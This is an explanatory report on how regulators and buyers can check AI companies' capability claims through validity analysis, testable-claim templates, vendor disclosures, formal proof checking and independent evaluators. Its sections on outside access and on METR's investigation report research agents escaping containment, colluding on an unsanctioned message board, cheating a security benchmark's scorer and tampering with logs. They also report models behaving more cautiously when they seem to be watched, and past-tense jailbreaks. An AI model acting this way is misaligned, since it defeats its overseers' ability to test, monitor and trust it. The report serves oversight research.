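# Independent research as evidence for AI regulators: how to check what companies say their systems can do

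## Why regulators need evidence that companies did not produce

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that do work that normally requires human intelligence, such as writing code, summarising a document or reading a medical scan. The companies that build and sell these systems describe what they can do in advertisements, technical reports and submissions to government. Regulators often have to make decisions based on those descriptions, and they are at a disadvantage because the company ran most of the tests, keeps the records and chooses which results to publish.

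Several kinds of public body make decisions that depend on what an AI system can do. A consumer protection authority may have to decide whether a firm can keep advertising a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. A medical device regulator may have to decide whether hospitals can use a program that flags strokes on brain scans. A procurement body buying for a ministry or a school district has to decide whether a fraud-detection tool is worth its price. An AI office supervises the developers of the most capable models and decides whether a developer must add safeguards. The European Union's AI Office has had the power to do this since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

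### Terms

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, how well, and under what conditions. Suppose a company tells hospitals that its assistant summarises patient records with 95% accuracy. The claim gives the task and the level of performance but omits the conditions: whose records, in what language, and who decided whether a summary was accurate. A regulator cannot check the claim without these details.

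The hospital would buy a product built around a model. The model is the trained program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an output. The product adds instructions, search tools, filters and a screen for the user. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the vendor is the company that sells the product. They may be the same company. If the vendor of the hospital assistant quotes the developer's test score for the model, that score does not measure how well the assistant performs.

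A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A well-known example is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a system, before or after its release. Evaluations include benchmarks and also experiments, such as one in which some volunteers attempt a task with the AI and others with only a search engine. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort that testers use to get a system's best performance. A model that fails a programming task on one attempt may pass when testers let it run its code, read the error messages and try again, so a report of failure means little without a description of the elicitation.

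An evaluator is independent if it has no stake in the result. A university group that uses public money to test the assistant on its own hospital's records is independent, but a consultancy that depends on the vendor for its next contract is not, even if its staff are scrupulous.

### Incentives to overstate and to understate

Companies can gain sales and investment by overstating what their systems can do. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. By 17 July 2026 its market value was $65 billion and it planned a further share listing in Shanghai, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. That valuation is roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue and depends heavily on what investors expect its models to do. This does not show that Z.ai exaggerated, and one of its main claims was about right. It had called its model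 GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) when it was released, though it was behind the leading American models and about level overall with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025.

When a capability is dangerous, companies have an incentive to understate it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a safety framework with capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold triggers stronger controls on security and release, which cost money and can delay a launch. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious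 one. So a developer gains if its tests find nothing. It can get that result without falsifying anything if it gives the model few attempts and no tools, and stops testing after a week.

Weak documentation rules make this worse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger where no rule requires the records and no outsider reads them. It cites common legal advice to companies against putting dangers in writing. This argument about incentives does not show that any particular developer has buried a result, and some evidence points the other way. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

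The EU's AI Act avoids part of the problem by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer cannot lower that number by testing less. But the amount of training computation is only a proxy for capability, and it may be becoming a worse one, since developers can now improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power while it works out an answer.

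A developer can have reasons both to overstate and to understate what the same model can do. It wants customers to believe that its coding agent can find and fix flaws in large programs, and would like regulators to believe that the agent is not much use to a hacker. Fixing flaws and exploiting them take overlapping skills, so an agency that compares the sales material with the safety report may find them hard to reconcile.

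Even a developer with no wish to mislead can publish a picture that is too narrow. In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and reproduced the GPQA Diamond result that DeepSeek had reported. It also compared the model with American ones on two groups of benchmarks, those that DeepSeek had chosen for its technical report and others that the report did not include. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the overall result: V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, and it lagged the leading American models by about eight months. DeepSeek's published number was accurate, and a reader who had only DeepSeek's report would still have lacked half the comparison. (CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, so its own choice of benchmarks deserves a look too.)

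*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report tests, lists questions that would expose this kind of selection, such as whether the developer ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether the published results come from a different version than the one on sale. The paper calls unreported evaluations a "file-drawer" risk. Martino Lena describes a less visible kind of selection. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions, so the AI Office could obtain every test result without learning why testing stopped when it did.

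*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) extends the concern to AI measurement as a whole, arguing that it operates under the same competitive pressures and institutional incentives as the products. If this is right, a regulator that replaces a company's benchmark with someone else's also has to ask who built the replacement, and for whom.

### What outsiders cannot see

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial published in *Science* in August 2026, Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) are also the hardest to verify. The evidence comes from evaluations of unreleased models and from containment experiments, which test whether a model stays inside the computing environment its developer set up for it. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories can see either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research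 models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but observes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did investigate one incident, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for the use of a model, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Outsiders could examine the break-in once OpenAI had disclosed it and chosen to help, so the case does not contradict Holz's point about discovery. Government testers in the United States depend on similar goodwill. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes CAISI's voluntary testing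 arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues find that much of this never reaches policymakers. Leading companies also have models in-house that are more capable than the ones they sell. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a university cannot build its own copy to check the results.

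Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, including protecting intellectual property and keeping their models secure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts this and proposes giving qualified outsiders access instead of publishing everything. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) makes a similar case by comparison with other industries. Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, and drug companies do not get the final say on their own trials. The analogy is good support for the principle but weaker support for any audit a regulator could commission today because, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, no standard yet exists for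 what a rigorous AI audit involves.

Outsiders can check a few capability claims without relying on the company's word. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) discusses the hacking disclosures alongside new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that other people could check. Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the widening gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to check them. Claims that a system can make diagnoses, detect fraud or give legal advice don't come with comparable proofs.

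### The evaluation gap

Even with full access, people who test a system can draw the wrong conclusions from the results. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

Benchmarks are part of the problem. On a multiple-choice test, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, without the skill the test is meant to measure. The questions and answers may also have been in the model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and most developers neither track nor disclose it. A score for one country may also be of little use to a ministry in another. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

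Real use also differs from testing in other ways that benchmark scores don't measure. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. A vendor who changed a chatbot's tone this way could keep quoting the old scores in good faith. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. In another study, an AI agent produced working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

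The tests in these examples made systems look better than they were, but tests can also miss dangers. Researchers have got past models' safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, and no test plan will anticipate every such trick. More recently, in August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. Krywko relates that the answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they could make models look safer than they are, since developers' own staff do much of the safety testing.

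Medical device regulation offers a precedent for narrowing the gap. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes how an incident database at the US Food and Drug Administration revealed devices whose failures varied with patients' race, and how these failures, found after release, informed regulators' later guidelines on whom companies should include in trials before release.

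### What developers know better

Developers know their systems best, so outside evidence is not better by default. They know what went into the training, they have had months to learn which prompts and tools get the best results from a model, and they can ask the person who built a component. Outsiders need access to those people too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving an auditor nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, and few public agencies could staff such a team.

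Outsiders are also often short of time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute published before taking its present name in February 2025, reports that the institute's quickest automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. These tests gave low confidence that the testers had found the most advanced capabilities. The deepest assessments, with expert testers and sometimes human volunteers, could take several weeks. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit anything close to what a well-motivated user might achieve. It also warned that testers overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use to score it. It considered the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Academic studies often describe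 models that developers have already replaced, though a regulator who waits for better evidence may leave the public exposed.

A hurried or underfunded outside study can be wrong where the company is right, and an agency that prefers it only because it is independent will make bad decisions. CAISI made better use of both kinds of evidence when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It repeated DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test to rule out errors in its own set-up. Its score agreed with DeepSeek's, which gave it some grounds to trust its results on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported.

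## Turning a company's claim into one that can be tested

OpenAI has said its model GPT-4 shows "human-level performance" on graduate exams, and Anthropic has credited Claude with "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". A regulator can't test either statement as it stands, because it is unclear how far either applies beyond the exam questions. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the two statements to introduce a three-step method for policymakers.

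The first step is to decide whether the claim is about a quality that testers can measure directly. They can measure a model's arithmetic accuracy, for example, by giving it sums and counting the right answers. Salaudeen and colleagues call a quality of this sort a criterion. An abstract quality, such as intelligence or reasoning, is called a construct, and testers can only measure something they take to be a sign of it. The second step is to write the claim out in full, such as "this model can serve as a calculator" or "this model is intelligent". The third is to ask whether the evidence supports it. High scores on standardised maths tests are good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but high scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems are much weaker evidence that it is intelligent, because those problems test only part of what people mean by intelligence.

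The third step is to assess validity, the degree to which a test result supports the claim drawn from it. The same score can be strong evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A regulator can therefore accept that a company reported its score correctly and still reject the claim the company bases on it.

Many product claims are harder to sort than these, including the hospital assistant's advertised 95% accuracy. Two doctors might disagree about whether a summary that leaves out an old allergy is accurate. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) borrow a method from the social sciences that separates four levels. For the hospital assistant, the background concept would be the loose idea of an accurate summary. The systematised concept would be an explicit definition, perhaps that no sentence contradicts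 the record and no omission could change the patient's treatment. The measurement instrument would be a scoring form for doctors, and the measurements would be the scores on individual summaries. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers and practitioners appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. If a vendor does this, its only definition of "accurate" is whatever its scoring tool measures.

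### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest checking the evidence for five kinds of validity, each of which catches a different failure.

A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases. The hospital vendor's test would lack it if every record came from a short, routine admission, because the assistant will also have to summarise stays of several months. Criterion validity concerns whether the results agree with a standard, or criterion, that people already trust. If the vendor used a second AI model to score the summaries, the hospital would want to know how closely those scores match the judgement of experienced doctors.

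A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Suppose the vendor's software gave summaries credit for each phrase they shared with the record. The score would partly measure copying, so a clumsy extract could score higher than a good paraphrase. Language skills or exam technique can similarly raise scores on tests meant to measure something else.

A result has external validity if it holds in other settings. A product that summarizes neatly typed notes well at a teaching hospital may not do as well with scanned handwriting at a rural clinic. This is probably the first thing for a buyer to check, because the vendor may never have tried the product on records like the buyer's.

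Consequential validity concerns the effects of interpreting a result and acting on it. Salaudeen and colleagues consider it at risk when results systematically disadvantage certain groups. For example, an average of 95% could hide far worse summaries for patients whose notes are partly in a second language. If the hospital relied on the average, most of the errors would affect those patients.

### What a high GPQA score supports

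Salaudeen and colleagues apply the method to GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Question Answering), a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of the questions right. CAISI used a subset, GPQA Diamond, to check DeepSeek's reported score. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that a company might make based on a high GPQA score.

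The narrowest claim is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this. Experts curated the questions, which helps content validity, and Salaudeen and colleagues judge that performance carries over to other graduate-level assessments, which helps external validity. Their main reservation is that, without clear guidance on how to read a score, people may assume a high-scoring model has the general expertise of a biologist or a chemist.

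GPQA is weaker evidence for the broader claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences, because it has no questions on medicine or engineering and all its questions are multiple-choice. A company could support this claim by also testing the model in more fields and with open-ended questions.

GPQA offers little support for the broadest claim, that the model has general graduate-level reasoning ability. To support it, a company would need to show that its tests covered diverse kinds of reasoning, that GPQA scores agreed with established tests of reasoning, and that the ability extended to tasks outside science, such as logic puzzles or philosophical argument. It could also compare GPQA scores with results on real graduate exams. Until someone does that work, Salaudeen and colleagues regard GPQA-based claims that a model outperforms scientists as unvalidated.

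The reviewers describe their ratings as subjective, and others might be more generous on particular points. The ranking of the three claims is harder to dispute, because each broader claim needs all the evidence for the narrower one and more. The ranking concerns the strength of the evidence and leaves open what the models can do. A model with a high GPQA score may well reason at graduate level in many fields, and a company that has better evidence of this can present it.

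### A template for a testable claim

Published test results often lack the details a regulator would need for this kind of analysis. *Evaluation Cards* examined more than 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the maximum length of the answer. Where a developer and an outside group had both published results for the same test, the outside groups reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none.

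Model and benchmark names can also be ambiguous. "GPT-4" can refer to several versions of a model. In one example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, came from the advanced section of a smaller version called MATH-500. Such differences may help explain why scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of the cases where more than one organisation had reported on the same measure. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers had nothing to compare them with.

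A regulator can ask the company to fill in seven details before anyone argues about the evidence.

| Part of the claim | What the company should state |
| --- | --- |
| Version | The exact release of the model and product, and the settings customers receive |
| Task | What the system takes in and what it has to produce |
| Users or data | Who will use it or whose data it will handle, and how testers should choose the sample |
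| Comparison | What the result is better or worse than, such as current practice or a rival product |
| Measure | What counts as success, and who decides |
| Conditions | The tools, time, number of attempts and human help allowed |
| Allowed error | How many failures are tolerable, of what kind, and how uncertain the figure may be |

The hospital vendor's sales claim was "Our assistant summarises patient records with 95% accuracy." A testable version might read:

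> Release 3.2 of the assistant, with the settings that hospitals receive, drafts a one-page summary from the full record of an adult leaving a general medical ward. On English-language records drawn at random from hospitals that supplied no data for its development, 95% of drafts contain no error or omission that could change the patient's treatment. Two doctors judge this by comparing each draft with the record, without knowing who wrote it. This share is at least as high as for summaries written by the hospitals' own doctors. The assistant has one attempt at each record, and nobody edits the draft. The test must be large enough to rule out a true share below 92%.

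The choice of measure makes the biggest difference. If the vendor had counted accurate sentences, a 20-sentence summary with one false sentence would score 95%, so the sales claim could be true even if every summary contained a mistake. The rewritten claim counts whole summaries, so the same product could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many summaries contain a mistake that could affect treatment.

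The last sentence of the rewritten claim determines how much testing the vendor must do. A test on a sample estimates the true share that would pass, and a confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with that estimate. If 95 of 100 summaries pass, the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 89% to 98%, which does not rule out a true share below 92%. If 570 of 600 pass, the share is the same but the interval narrows to roughly 93% to 97%, so the vendor has met the condition.

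Much of this should take an honest vendor little extra work, since advertising law may already require it to hold evidence for the figure it quotes. For critical areas such as healthcare, Salaudeen and colleagues would go further and have developers state, before deployment, which capability claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims.

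A precise claim can still cover the wrong cases. The rewritten version leaves out children, intensive care and any record not in English, and a vendor filling in the template alone could choose the ward where its product does best. The regulator or buyer should therefore choose the task and data to match the intended use, and let the vendor say where it can't support the claim.

### What vendors disclose when public buyers ask

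American cities and counties have been asking vendors for much of this information. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, publishes a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for vendors, including how they measure their product's performance and how well it currently performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some public and others with restricted access. Two researchers scored the answers independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that gives one point for minimal disclosure, two for partial and three for substantive. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

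Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got full marks on that. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure. For instance, a vendor might name word error rate, the standard measure of mistakes in speech transcription, without giving its product's rate.

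The vendors that did give numbers often left out what they had tested. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which has most of the same gaps as the hospital claim. Another reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not have repeated a vendor's test or compared two products on the same data.

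Interviews by Kuehnert and colleagues suggest several reasons why the 21 left out their results, though they did not establish the reason in each case. The coalition puts completed FactSheets in a searchable public registry, and vendors saw them as a chance to advertise, with one wanting to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Detailed results could expose a vendor to legal risk or help its competitors, and it had little to gain by publishing them. Results were also easy to omit because vendors typed their answers into open text boxes and the coalition's reviewers mainly checked that the form was complete. Some vendors filled it in because they wanted to join the coalition, which requires it. Buyers did not always press for results either. A finance specialist at one city agency wanted to know only how the product would solve the problem, not the technical details, though a good performance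 test would have helped to answer that.

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether their answers were true. A vendor that left out its results may still have a good product that it has tested extensively. The sample is also small compared with the hundreds of vendors that have used the FactSheet.

Replacing the open questions with separate boxes for the version, test data, measure and result, as in the template, would make gaps visible, but vendors would still have reasons to leave them. One agency got franker answers by telling a vendor to do the best it could and treating the form as the start of a conversation. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works best as a first step, followed by testing or outside evaluation. A city buying a system can make those a condition of the contract, and a regulator with legal powers can demand the results confidentially, which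 reduces the vendor's worry about competitors.

### Claims that outsiders can check from the output alone

Mathematical proofs are among the few outputs that outsiders can check without the company's test results or access to the model. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude and wrote it in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

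The proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and others who use the language certified it as correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had confirmed four things:

- The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
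- The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported doing this.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that similar checks on computers at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. A 76,000-line version that Anthropic staff posted on 25 November passed too. Rubinstein ran the check of the original proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That would be a serious conflict of interest in most evaluations, but here the result comes from the checking programs, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the work.

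Outsiders may still need a company to lend them computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had produced earlier. The proof was 13 million lines long, and the blogger's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the blogger time on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

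Even here, it matters whether the evidence matches the claim. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. No one could prove that version, but a subtler mistake could produce a statement that can be proved but differs from the one in the announcement.

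A company can also publish Lean code that covers less than its paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main results, but a reader who saw the code attached could easily have assumed that it did.

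For the Riemann hypothesis, the match is exact, and the proof is much better evidence of mathematical ability than any score on Olympiad problems. But the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a theorem, and their statement does not mention Claude. "Claude can prove famous theorems" is a separate capability claim, and several parts of its template are still blank.

The proof shows that a mathematician working with Claude succeeded once, but not how reliably they could do so. The Lean code would be the same if the two had failed at 50 other problems first, so a regulator who wanted a success rate would need a record of all the attempts. The proof also doesn't show the cost of the computing or the staff time, and without that it is hard to say who else could do the same.

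The human share of the work is also uncertain. The main evidence is a letter by Alpöge, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards the right setting and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced, so some of the credit may belong to a competitor's system. The letter may be accurate, but it is the account of one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude, and no program checked it as Lean checked the proof. It also gives the length of a written-out version of the proof as more than 250,000 pages, when the real figure was about 60,000. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge later called the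 larger figure a joke.

The proof also does not show how far the ability extends. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the ability does not reach much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A hospital deciding whether to buy a record summariser built on Claude would still need to test it on patient records.

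## Choosing, paying and protecting independent evaluators

A hospital that wants to test an AI tool that summarises patient records could ask a university group, a government institute, a nonprofit evaluator or a commercial firm. The best choice depends on the claim being tested. Judging summaries takes doctors and a sample of records, both of which the hospital can supply. Finding out whether a new model would help a hacker takes specialists in frontier models, and usually access that only the developer can grant.

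| Evaluator | Expertise | Access | Speed | Main conflict of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government institutes, such as CAISI | Testing leading models, especially for security risks | Mostly voluntary agreements with developers | Days for automated tests, weeks for deeper ones | Political pressure and national rivalry |
| Universities | Particular fields, such as medicine or law | Usually the product that any customer can buy | Often slower than the release of new models | Grants and free computing from companies |
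| Nonprofits, such as METR | Frontier models and how they fail | Sometimes deep, on terms the developer accepts | Days to months | Need for continued access; personal ties |
| Commercial firms | Large staffs and experience of audit procedures | By contract | Fast, if the client pays for enough people | Fees and other business from the company under test |

These are tendencies, and individual bodies differ. A government institute, for instance, has no product to sell but may keep its methods secret. In September 2026 the US government was using an unpublished framework to decide which frontier models companies could release. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the policy, sued, and received 132 pages of records that revealed only a small part of it. A pass is of little use to a hospital or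 a foreign regulator if nobody outside the government can read the criteria.

Even a well-funded nonprofit can depend on developers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. It also has to protect confidential information. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers and regulators both have some reason to ask about an evaluator's security before sharing anything with it.

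### Questions that test independence

Most evaluators describe themselves as independent. A regulator can check by asking four questions:

- Who chose the evaluator, and who pays it?
- Who decided what it would examine?
- Who can delay, cut or block its report?
- Who loses money, access or a job if the result is bad?

Payment is the most familiar problem. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside the company to attack its newest models in search of weaknesses and to test its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If Accenture wrote a harsh report, it could lose a large contract and strain its relations with an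 important supplier. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its announcement, saying that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. It does accept free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its head, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. He has suggested two ways to pay for audits on a larger scale. Companies could contribute to a common fund, or audits could follow the rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Under the second option, the company still pays, but the auditor has much less reason to please it because the company no longer decides who gets next year's contract.

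*Frontier AI Auditing* (lead author Brundage) proposes several more safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would have something to lose by being too lenient as well as by being too harsh.

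### What METR could and could not investigate at OpenAI

The choice of scope mattered a great deal when METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

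They learned a lot in that time. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated computing environment, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages on the board. The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

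But OpenAI had set the dates to be covered, and the scope the two sides agreed on 29 July excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how to fix it. METR had published a list of questions for such investigations a day earlier. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list included whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

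OpenAI did address training in its own report. According to MINT Research, the company found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model involved in the break-in, and wrote that "This behavior was subsequently reinforced". That admission was damaging, so OpenAI was not simply hiding the subject. But readers had only the company's explanation of why the agents behaved as they did, because the independent account covered only their actions.

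A reader commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate, but METR needed OpenAI's. If METR had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's report. The restriction may also be temporary. In November OpenAI agreed that METR would study misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions.

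### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has to take the company's word for many things can reach only limited conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make those limits clear to readers.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can assess mainly the properties of a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company, including those from models it uses only internally. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions about the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company.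 Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Suppose a developer states that its model has never tried to disable monitoring during internal use. An AAL-1 auditor might test the model, read a summary of the company's monitoring records, and report that the model behaved well in the tests and that the summary showed no attempts. An AAL-2 auditor might search the records and interview the people who keep them, and could then draw a conclusion about what the company had recorded. That auditor could still miss an incident if someone had deleted the entry. To rule that out, an auditor would need a way to verify that the records were complete. Researchers have to solve problems like this before anyone can offer AAL-4.

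Even when an audit was done at a high level, a change to the model or the software around it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. The paper therefore recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. For the hospital assistant, an audit of release 3.2 might lapse as soon as the vendor installs release 3.3.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" frontier AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. METR has been cautious about the word "auditing" too, explaining in an undated statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing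 Role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

Cotra's objection is weaker for ordinary product claims. Two doctors can check a summary against the patient's record, and a vendor can put the error rate it promises in writing. For claims about loss of control, though, a regulator may do better to ask for the evidence and several experts' interpretations of it than to ask for a certificate.

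### Evaluators inside the companies

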